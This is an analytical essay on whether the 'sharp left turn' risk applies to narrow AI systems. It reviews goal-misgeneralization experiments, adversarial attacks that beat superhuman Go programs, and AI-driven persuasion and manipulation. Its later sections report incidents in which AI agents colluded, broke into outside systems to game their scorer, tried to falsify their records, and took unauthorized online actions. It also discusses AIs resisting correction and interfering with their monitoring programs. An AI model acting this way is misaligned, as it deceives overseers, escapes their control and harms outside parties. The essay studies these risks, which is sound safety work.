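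Cruder forms of resistance need much less general reasoning. Suppose a narrow AI controls a water system, and engineers who notice that some districts are dry partly close a valve by hand. The AI detects a drop in pressure, as it would after a burst pipe, and opens other valves until its readings recover. It has undone the correction without representing the engineers. They can still cut its power, since nothing in its training concerns electricity. A game-playing agent could also learn to avoid a character that removes it from the game, if it loses points when removed, without having any concept of a human operator. A system can resist a correction in these ways only if the correction shows up among the things it represents and can affect. This depends more on the content of its training than on how many tasks it does, and a coding agent's training includes a great deal about people and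 AI systems.

Humans can also fail to correct a system that doesn't resist correction. The three-claim version of the scenario requires only that humans don't intervene successfully, and they may be too slow to do so. A narrow system that acts faster than people can follow would meet that condition even if it had no knowledge of humans.

A comment on *To determine alignment difficulty* argues that a capable system's tendency to protect its goals can help alignment. If those goals start out close enough to the intended ones, the system will notice gaps in its own reliability and work to close them, so alignment would strengthen as capability grows. The commenter concedes that the same process makes things worse if the goals start out wrong, and disagrees with Yudkowsky about how close they need to be. This dispute doesn't apply to a narrow system that doesn't represent its own goals. Such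 a system won't defend a bad goal against retraining, but it won't repair a slightly flawed one either, so its developers have to make all the repairs.

A sufficiently inventive specialized AI would acquire some of the self-knowledge that this premise requires, if an argument by Soares is right. Byrnes describes the argument when considering an AI that uses open-ended discovery to work on one technical problem, such as designing proteins. Soares argues that this kind of discovery requires a system to think about its own thinking. The system would then begin to reflect on its goals and might come to understand them differently. Byrnes is unsure whether to accept this and would want to know how the particular AI works.

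### Harm that nobody can undo

When a chess program fails, it loses a game, and its developers can start another. Whether a failure is permanent depends on what the system's actions affect, and narrow systems differ from each other in this as much as they differ from general ones.

Breadth still matters here because it gives a system ways to affect the world that nobody granted it. A general reasoner that can only send messages might work out how to persuade someone, earn money or order equipment. A narrow system can affect the world only in the ways people set up for it. Some researchers expect specialized tools, such as physics simulators and chip-design programs, to be safe because they aren't in a strategic position in the world. That is plausible for a simulator whose results go to a few scientists.

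People can also give a narrow system great power. Yudkowsky's examples of systems that developers must get right on the first try include one that people have explicitly authorized to build nanotechnology, and such a system wouldn't need to escape or deceive anyone. A task can also sound narrow and still need powerful means. Soares discusses getting an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Any technology that can copy a strawberry cell by cell could do many other things.

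### Which reading the argument supports

The texts come closest to the harm-only reading. They use the name "sharp left turn" only for general systems, which fits the strict reading, but their reasons concern power. None of them argues that narrow systems keep the right goals, and Yudkowsky's "at all" suggests that they don't. The texts give less support to the other half of the harm-only reading, that only a general reasoner could cause a catastrophe. They mostly assume this without arguing for it, and the authorized builder of nanotechnology is a possible exception.

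The strict reading fails logically, because the water system satisfies the first four premises without leaving its domain. It could still be true in practice if narrow skills always broke down before the goals separated. The harm-only reading is right about the chess engine, but it treats generality as the only source of resistance and reach. A system can also get these from what it learned about, how fast it acts and what people connect it to. The unrestricted reading therefore remains logically possible for some narrow systems, mainly those that control something important in an open domain.

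The argument implies a higher risk of catastrophe from general reasoners than from narrow systems. In Soares's account, most of the danger has one cause, because the competence that lets a system find new options also lets it find reasons to avoid shutdown and ways to gain power. In a narrow system, catastrophe requires three conditions with separate causes: the system finds new options, correction fails, and the system can do irreversible harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each condition has a one in two chance. All three occur together half the time if a single cause produces them, but one time in eight if they are independent. Developers can also prevent catastrophe in the narrow system by removing any one condition.

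## What systems trained for a single domain have shown

The strict reading requires a narrow system's skills to break down before its goal diverges from the intended one. But some small agents that play simple video games kept their skill and used it for the wrong goal. Programs that play Go far better than any human did fail in skill while keeping the right goal.

### A coin at the end of the level

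Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. A program generates the levels, so an agent has to learn how to run and jump in general rather than memorize a route. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. It practised for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, and in every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

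The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score throughout training, and the agent had learned something closer to "go right". The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

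A further test showed that "go right" described only part of what the network had learned. The network has two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, but the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to that estimate. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals. This counts a little against Millidge's view that judging generalizes better than acting, although the critic predicts future reward, while Millidge's reward models judge finished outcomes.

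Two other games gave similar results. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, a mouse learned to go to that corner and kept doing so when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, the agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it treated keys as a goal rather than a means to the reward, and went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

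### Agents that change their own situation

The researchers created the unfamiliar situation in these games, whereas in the sharp left turn the system creates it by becoming more capable. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two very simple agents that do this on a small scale.

The first agent moves around a grid, gaining a point for each apple and losing a point whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy the next monster that touches it. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. Shah and colleagues then let it play for 200 steps. By about step 25 it had often destroyed every monster, a situation it had rarely seen in training. It kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. An agent trained on episodes of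 100 steps, long enough to experience a world without monsters, behaved almost exactly as intended.

The second agent earns points by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. It never stops learning, and nobody resets its environment. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Then it became good enough to clear the whole forest, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In a version where trees could not grow back from nothing, the agent drove them extinct. The reward was correct and penalized overcutting in both versions, but in the second the penalty came too late to help.

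A third agent shows that the same system can fail in either way. It moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it often had an expert partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When Shah and colleagues gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed skilfully past every obstacle and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own penalties. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. The first change led to goal misgeneralization and the second to a capability failure. Which failure comes first therefore depends on what changes in the environment as well as on the system.

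### How strong this evidence is

These early results from small networks show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. Shah and colleagues say they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce it. The agent that followed its partner is an exception, because they found that case in a system other researchers had built for another purpose.

It is also hard to tell a wrong goal from a missing skill. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares how well two hypotheses explain an agent's path, one that the agent is pursuing some reward and the other that it is a "device" that responds to whatever is in front of it by fixed rules. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading to the wrong place came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered. But the researchers constructed these paths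 by hand, and they concede the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. The definition also requires the agent to earn a low reward, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that neither of the two founding papers formally defines how low the reward must be.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. The CoinRun agent may not meet it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied agents trained on the same game and found signs that their internal state does not represent the coin. An agent that can't perceive coins arguably lacks a skill the task requires. Still, it runs and jumps competently to the wrong place, and the missing representation matters more for the remedy than for whether the agent meets the condition.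 Trinh and colleagues let agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved their results. But agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask tended to ask only after making a mistake.

Later authors use the term "goal misgeneralization" more loosely. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a case study of it in which the goal position and the strip of lava stay the same throughout training. An agent can solve this environment by memorizing a route, and may then get lost in a new layout. Langosco and colleagues would call getting lost a capability failure, and they consider varied training a precondition for goal misgeneralization.

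Small agents can have fairly stable preferences, rather than behaving more or less arbitrarily, in situations that their training left open. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again with another object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. Although nothing in training required an agent's choices to be consistent, a ranking of the objects based on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs with about 90% accuracy.

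The preferences themselves are harder to foresee. Brown and Young's agents relied on shape more than colour, but an agent trained earlier by Langosco and colleagues relied on colour. It had learned to reach a yellow line, and when offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young could predict their agents' choices from training history with a simple model, but only in these toy mazes.

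Researchers often use these small agents to explain a risk from much broader systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates goal misgeneralization with the coin example, although it is mainly about general-purpose AI, which can do or be adapted to do a wide range of tasks. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), has the same focus but adds that narrow AI can also be highly relevant to risk, and it uses evidence from narrow systems throughout. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts the report's definition and so treats narrow systems such as self-driving cars as out of scope. That scope may be sensible, but it isn't evidence that narrow systems are free of goal misgeneralization, which researchers first demonstrated in agents narrower than a self-driving car.

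### Training on cases that separate the goals

The coin agent learned the wrong goal from 100,000 levels because none of them separated it from the right one. Suppose instead that the coin is somewhere other than the far right in a share *q* of levels, so that those levels do separate the two goals. If each level is drawn independently, the chance that none of *n* levels separates the goals is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is about 0.37, so more than a third of agents trained on 100 levels would never meet a case in which the goals differ. With 1,000 levels, the chance falls to about 0.00004.

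In a closed domain, developers don't have to rely on a large *n*, because they can set *q* directly in the program that generates the levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and raising that share improved its reliability further.

However, an agent can meet many separating cases and still learn the wrong goal. The agent that hoarded shields got points for apples in training and never for shields. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of separating levels in three maze games from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In one game, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the mouse learned to run to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere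 in about 10% of the training levels. A version of the keys and chests game needed about the same share. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

The reason is that a rare mistake barely lowers the average score. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 on each level, and training stops once its average is within 0.02 of the best possible. If 1% of levels separate the right goal from the wrong one, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 point on each of those levels, or 0.01 on average, which is within the tolerance. Training may leave such an agent unchanged, even after thousands of separating levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen, but not that it will, since some other tendency of the training process may lead to the right goal.

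They propose choosing levels by regret, the difference between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score there. A second program finds levels with high regret and trains the agent on them. If the mouse always runs to the corner, levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, so the mouse gets more of them. In theory, an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum does nearly as well as possible on every mix of levels, so it can't have a wrong goal that greatly lowers its score on any of them. In the experiments, the best version of this method avoided the failure at every nonzero share they tried. But it was given the exact best score for each level. A version that had to estimate the best score did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game.

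Both the adjustable *q* and the search for regret need a person or program to produce the separating cases and score them correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this as an assumption, which is reasonable for a maze but often fails in an open domain. Shah and colleagues point out that training always leaves many features of the world fixed, such as the absence of a major war, and that a learned goal may depend on any of them. The water system, for example, may have trained only in years when every district had working sensors. If nobody thinks to vary that, more years of the same data won't help, because the share of training cases with broken sensors stays at zero and (1 − 0)ⁿ equals 1 however large *n* is.

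Even a developer who suspects where two goals would lead to different behavior may be unable to judge which behavior is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a system trained on labels that are always correct. The system may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. These differ only where the engineer is wrong, for example about code written to deceive. To separate the two goals in training, the engineer would need correct labels for the cases he or she gets wrong.

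The order of training may also matter. In Brown and Young's two-stage experiments, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. Brown and Young did not test whether separating cases can remove a goal an agent already has, but their result suggests that including such cases from the start is safer.

### Why AlphaZero's goal stays fixed

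Small maze agents are neither very skilled nor very inventive, so they are a weaker test of what happens when skill grows far beyond its starting point than game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. According to Byrnes, the cycle that drives the sharp left turn consists of generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on them.

AlphaZero has all three within a board game. Its neural network takes a position and produces a set of promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores many possible continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to better match the search's move choices and the actual results of the games. The search generates possible moves, its results and the rules of the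 game select the better ones, and the improved network carries what it has learned into the next round of games.

Byrnes quotes Pope as saying that this kind of self-improvement requires the learner to be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. AlphaZero meets this condition because the rules of the game determine who won.

The same rules also determine whether AlphaZero has achieved its goal. Its developers intended it to win, and each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so every new situation it creates for itself in training comes with a correct score for the intended goal. This leaves very little room for its goal to drift, even though it has what it needs for its skill to grow rapidly. In Byrnes's account of the sharp left turn, by contrast, no test shows whether the new options a system invents are good.

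This guarantee covers only the games that the program plays. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared AlphaZero-style training with perfect play in two games small enough for a computer to solve. It counted positions that one side would have lost against perfect play but won because its opponent, the same program, played too weakly. The result of such a game is correct, but the network learns from it that a losing position is good. Early mistakes like this can distort all later games. The paper's conclusion that superhuman play is not the same as perfect play also holds for Go, which it did not study.

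### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a Go program that learns by an improved version of AlphaZero's method. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat it. Each opponent played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

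The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under KataGo's computer rules, a few scattered enemy stones were enough to deny it the points for a large area. This is the closest these studies come to a goal failure, because human players normally agree to remove hopeless stones before counting, and KataGo arguably behaved like a player who had won under those rules. After a simple patch stopped KataGo from passing too early, this opponent lost all 1,000 games it played.

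Wang and colleagues then trained a second opponent against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The new opponent lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program when KataGo played without search. More search helped KataGo, but the attack still won 97.3% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used ten million steps per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attack won 72% of 50 games.

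The opponent played Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from records of its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to win. The same trick worked against several other leading Go programs.

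KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they built a Go program on a transformer, in case the flaw came from the type of neural network that Go programs usually use. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives these attackers' win rates, those reported by Wang and colleagues, and one figure from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research.

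| Go program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on positions from the attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on positions from the attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
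| KataGo after nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks the programs had trained on, and the original attacker almost never beat the retrained KataGo. But new attackers beat the programs with variations that looked much the same to a human. These attackers usually needed only a fraction of the computing power of the programs they attacked, and most of them used a ring again. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games at 512 search steps, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

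*ResTNet* (2024) combines the usual type of network with a transformer. The original attacker succeeded an average of 70.44% of the time against the ordinary network, and far less often against the combined one. The other defences also stopped that attacker, so measuring the combined network's robustness would require a new attacker trained against it.

KataGo's developer suspected that the network classifies groups of stones as safe or unsafe using a local rule that fails for large rings. The transformer program had the same weakness, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistake.

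In the ring attack, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and it often detected the danger only one move before it lost the group. Its goal of winning didn't change, but it badly misjudged the position, which is the reverse of what the sharp left turn argument predicts.

It also weakens the contrast between *m* and *g* on which the argument rests. Yudkowsky says that reality corrects wrong beliefs but not wrong goals. Yet KataGo continued to misjudge rings after an enormous number of games, because none of them penalized the error enough. Two methods that choose the same moves in every training position earn the same score, as do two goals that lead to the same moves. Training can therefore leave a system's method undetermined as well as its goal. The rules of Go had fixed KataGo's goal, so only its method could be wrong.

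Soares could reply that KataGo isn't a general reasoner. A person who falls for the ring trick can work out what happened and avoid it in the next game. KataGo doesn't learn while it plays and can't examine its own rule for judging groups, so it can lose to the same trick indefinitely. On this view, the failure reflects a limit of narrow systems, and a general reasoner would repair its skills but not its goals. This would preserve Soares's claim about general reasoners, but he would have to concede that superhuman skill in one domain can be fragile.

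### What remains of the strict reading

The strict reading does not hold for every narrow system. The CoinRun agent is very narrow, yet it remained skilled when it stopped behaving as intended. It kept steering competently towards the wrong place, which meets the definition of trying used here, whether or not it "really" had a goal.

The weaker claim that narrow skill usually fails first has more support. In CoinRun, only the coin's position changed, so running and jumping worked as before. But skill often collapses when a game's mechanics change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that game-playing agents fail on simplified versions of the games they trained on. Colour changes hardly affected the agents that received a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image, but most gameplay changes still defeated them.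 A system's goal is therefore most likely to fail before its skill when the environment works as it did in training but a cue that used to accompany success no longer does.

The Go results also support the weaker version, but they don't show that narrowness protects a system's goal. KataGo's goal was secure because Go is a closed domain and its rules scored the intended goal exactly in every game. The maze agents were just as narrow, but they learned the wrong goals because their designers had left out the cases that would have corrected them.

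The water system has neither. A burst main doesn't change how water flows through the other pipes, so much of the system's skill could survive, but normal sensor readings might no longer mean that households are getting water. None of these experiments tested a system that was both highly skilled and working in an open domain. For such systems, the maze agents are the closer precedent for how a goal can fail, and KataGo shows that great skill may fail too.

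## Single domains whose effects reach the wider world

The maze agents pursued the wrong goals with some skill, but the worst any of them could do was fail to reach the cheese. This fits the harm-only reading, on which only a general reasoner can turn a wrong goal into a catastrophe. But what happens in a maze has no effect outside it, and the same isn't true of every single domain. A system trained for persuasion works on people, one trained for computer security works on the kind of machines that run banks and hospitals, and one trained for biological design works on molecules that can affect living bodies. AI research is also a single domain, and it produces other AI systems. If the unrestricted reading is true of any narrow systems, it is most likely to be true of these, or of systems like the imaginary water AI.

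### Dangerous abilities that fit in one domain

The system authorized to build nanotechnology is one of five that an item in Yudkowsky's list describes as too dangerous for developers to learn about by trial and error. A second could design nanotechnology, get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. A third could get onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on computers it had broken into. A fourth can exchange messages with people and could operate them like machinery, and a fifth could improve itself until it acquired abilities like these.

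The abilities in Yudkowsky's list fall mostly within single domains: engineering, computer security, persuasion and AI research. Some of the systems combine domains, but the authorized builder and the manipulator each need only one. The list is about AGI, not narrow systems, and Yudkowsky may believe that only a general reasoner could be that good at any of these things. Still, each system is dangerous because of one or a few very strong skills, and he doesn't say it must have many others.

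Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, deliberately avoids requiring AGI. He considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion, military strategy or scientific research. They make plans using a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their model can predict what would happen if they had more computing power or if people tried to turn them off. AlphaGo makes plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. Carlsmith warns that even specialists with all three properties could be very dangerous. A hacking system could copy itself widely, and a manipulative one could change the result of an election. He thinks a system skilled at only one kind of science would be much less dangerous than one that could also hack, persuade and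 plan wars.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also doesn't rely on strategic awareness. It is about AI that would change the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way people could not stop. The paper lists three abilities that might be enough: doing science and engineering better than all the world's top experts together, copying itself very fast, and manipulating whole nations. It compares fast copying to a virus that kills its host. The virus doesn't have to be more intelligent than the host. It only has to get past the host's immune system, which the paper calls "a domain-specific problem". The paper also quotes a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in. One of his examples is a factory that makes bottles until its owner is bankrupt.

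The virus can cause unstoppable harm without general intelligence. But nobody trained it to do anything else, so it isn't evidence that training would give a narrow system the wrong goal.

Carlsmith also gives a good argument for the harm-only reading. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. Similarly, he argues, an AI that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and people would probably notice and correct the problem before it became a catastrophe. This is reassuring about a system with little power, but less so about one that already controls automated weapons, another of Carlsmith's examples.

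A narrow system that only improved methods for training AI could cause harm by producing a general reasoner with the wrong goal. The general reasoner would then directly cause the catastrophe, as the harm-only reading requires, but the original system's narrowness would not have prevented it.

### Misuse, error and unintended goals

A narrow system can harm people in three ways, and the sharp left turn argument is about only the third. The first is misuse, where the system does something harmful because its user wants it to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use Claude, the company's AI model, for hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and biological misuse. The second is error, where the system pursues the intended goal but fails, as KataGo did when it misjudged rings of stones. The third is competent pursuit of an unintended goal,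 where the system succeeds at something its developers never meant it to pursue.

One way to tell error, misuse and unintended goals apart as sources of harm is to imagine that the system becomes more skilled. Harm from error should then fall, while harm from an unintended goal should grow. Harm from misuse also grows, but it stops if the malicious user loses access. Carlsmith similarly calls unintended behaviour "misaligned" only if it results from a problem with the system's objectives. The ways a narrow system could help a terrorist are therefore a good reason to guard the system, but they are not evidence for the unrestricted reading.

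Four imaginary systems illustrate how far the argument goes in these domains. The table gives a rough judgement of each step.

| Step | Designs proteins | Designs and orders proteins | Changes stated opinions | Finds software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns a reusable method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps its skill far from training | For some proteins | For some proteins | Probably, on new issues | Probably, in new programs |
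| Training leaves the goal open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New options separate the goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resists correction | No | Hardly | Possibly, by persuading the people in charge | Possibly, if it can run programs |
| Does permanent harm | Only if people act on its designs | Only if its product can spread | Only through what people then do | Only if it can reach vital computers |

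### Two protein designers

Suppose a company trains an AI to design proteins that bind to a tumour. A program predicts how tightly each candidate will bind, and training rewards high predictions. Unlike a structure predictor, this system searches for a result, so it has a goal. The goal is a high prediction, whereas its developers want a safe drug. As it gets better at searching, it may find sequences for which the prediction is wrong, or which also bind to healthy tissue. But it doesn't represent anything that could stop it, and its output is only a string of letters. Chemists have to make the protein and test it before it can affect a patient, and the tests would usually reveal such failures.

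Concern about real biological design tools is mostly about misuse, in which the harmful goal comes from a person. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, contrasts these tools with chatbots. The design tools can predict a protein's structure, design a new protein or estimate the effect of a mutation, but require an expert user. The reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's public database and struggled to make sense of the results. Most of the biosecurity experts in the article worry more about skilled attackers than about novices.

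Suppose the company lets its AI order the proteins it designs from a supplier, without a scientist's approval. A bad design could then become a physical object, but somebody would still have to open the package and use the protein, which can't copy itself. The supplier could also check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, although the United States did not require this when the Transformer article appeared. If the supplier refused an order, the AI would need to know something about suppliers to respond. The risk would be much higher if the AI could order something that multiplies, because a single mistake might then be permanent.

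Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Transformer that he expects people to send their biological questions to AI agents, which will call on a set of narrow tools. A general model would decide what to design or order, so the combined system would not be narrow even though its tools were.

### A system that only changes opinions

The persuader's words can do more damage than the protein designer's sequences, because people may act on the words immediately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments close to the imaginary case, in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked with language models that tried to change their minds on political issues. The researchers measured how far the opinions people stated afterwards differed from those of a control group.

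In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, a small language model produced at least 12 replies and the reward model selected one. This increased the average shift in opinion from about 6 to about 9 points on a 100-point scale, which matched a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Across this model and a larger one, the method also lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points. Nobody had asked for less accuracy, and it doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The drop in accuracy looks like a by-product of a reward that measured only persuasion.

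In other experiments, the harmful behaviour earned the reward directly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model to win approval from simulated users. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user would approve. In one version, where only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the model learned to recognize them from background information and behaved normally with the rest. Someone who read 50 random conversations from that version would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change in the model's behaviour.

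The model competently pursued an unintended goal in a domain full of people, although real people might not respond as the simulated ones did. The manipulation emerged during training, so this is not quite a sharp left turn. The reward favoured manipulation, as the Goodfire essay would predict, so developers who looked in the right place could have found it before releasing the model.

A persuader's domain also includes the people who could correct it. If its developers talk to it about whether to retrain it, changing their minds is part of its usual task. But it would try to change their minds to avoid retraining only if it understood that it could be retrained, and it might not learn that from conversations about politics.

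A persuader that changed one vote in a hundred among ten million people would change 100,000 votes, enough to decide many elections. It is less clear whether the harm would be permanent, because opinions can change back. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. They also consider it unclear whether people would sit through long political conversations with an AI outside a survey. To cause a catastrophe, the persuader would have to get people to do something irreversible, such as starting a war, before anyone realized what it was doing.

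### A system that only finds software flaws

Suppose a company trains an AI to find flaws in software and rewards it for each flaw that a checking program confirms. The company wants safer software, but the AI may learn to aim for confirmations instead. If the AI can only read code and write reports, this wrong goal is mostly a nuisance. It might, for example, report thousands of trivial flaws and leave the serious ones for later. The greater danger is misuse, because a list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to criminals.

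An AI that finds software flaws could be more dangerous if it can run programs to test its findings. The program that checks those findings may have flaws of its own, and so may the programs that record what the AI does or shut it down when it breaks a rule. The AI could learn to interfere with all of them without having any concept of a human being, because they are programs like the others it searches for flaws. In this respect computer security is more dangerous than protein design, where the means of correcting the AI lie outside its domain. Running the AI on a computer with no connection to anything else could reduce the danger, but only if the isolation has no flaws either.

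### AI agents that broke out of security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

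Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They looked for a way to fool the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Stealing answers seems to have mattered less. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because they thought it would help the whole group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scoring program, not people. They feared that it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

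The incident closely matches the step in the argument where new situations make two goals lead to different behavior. An agent that wants to solve a task and one that wants to pass the test can behave identically when the task has a solution, but they act differently when it is impossible. These agents faced an impossible task and pursued a pass with great skill. A simple desire for a high score doesn't explain everything they did, though, since some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

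Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. Anthropic's first account treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models mistakenly believed that everything they could reach was part of a simulation.

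Anthropic later changed its mind. Its researchers reran parts of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 with clearer evidence that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

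These cases fall between error and the pursuit of an unintended goal. The models tried to complete the exercise, as their developers intended, but gave too little weight to limits that the developers took for granted. This behaviour does not require an accidental internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

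All of these agents were general models with a narrow task, so the incidents show that a narrow task doesn't limit a system's effects, but they don't show that a narrow system is dangerous. Some details support the harm-only reading. The OpenAI agents studied a research paper about their test, divided the work among hundreds of participants and pressed one another to take risks for the group. A system that understood only software flaws could have done very little of this. Biological design tools, by contrast, are narrow systems that people can use for many purposes, and so far any harmful purpose has to come from the user.

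### How much a specialist has to know

The persuader and the flaw finder support the unrestricted reading only if they can be superhuman at their tasks and still be narrow. That is doubtful, because great skill at persuasion or security may already require a broad model of the world.

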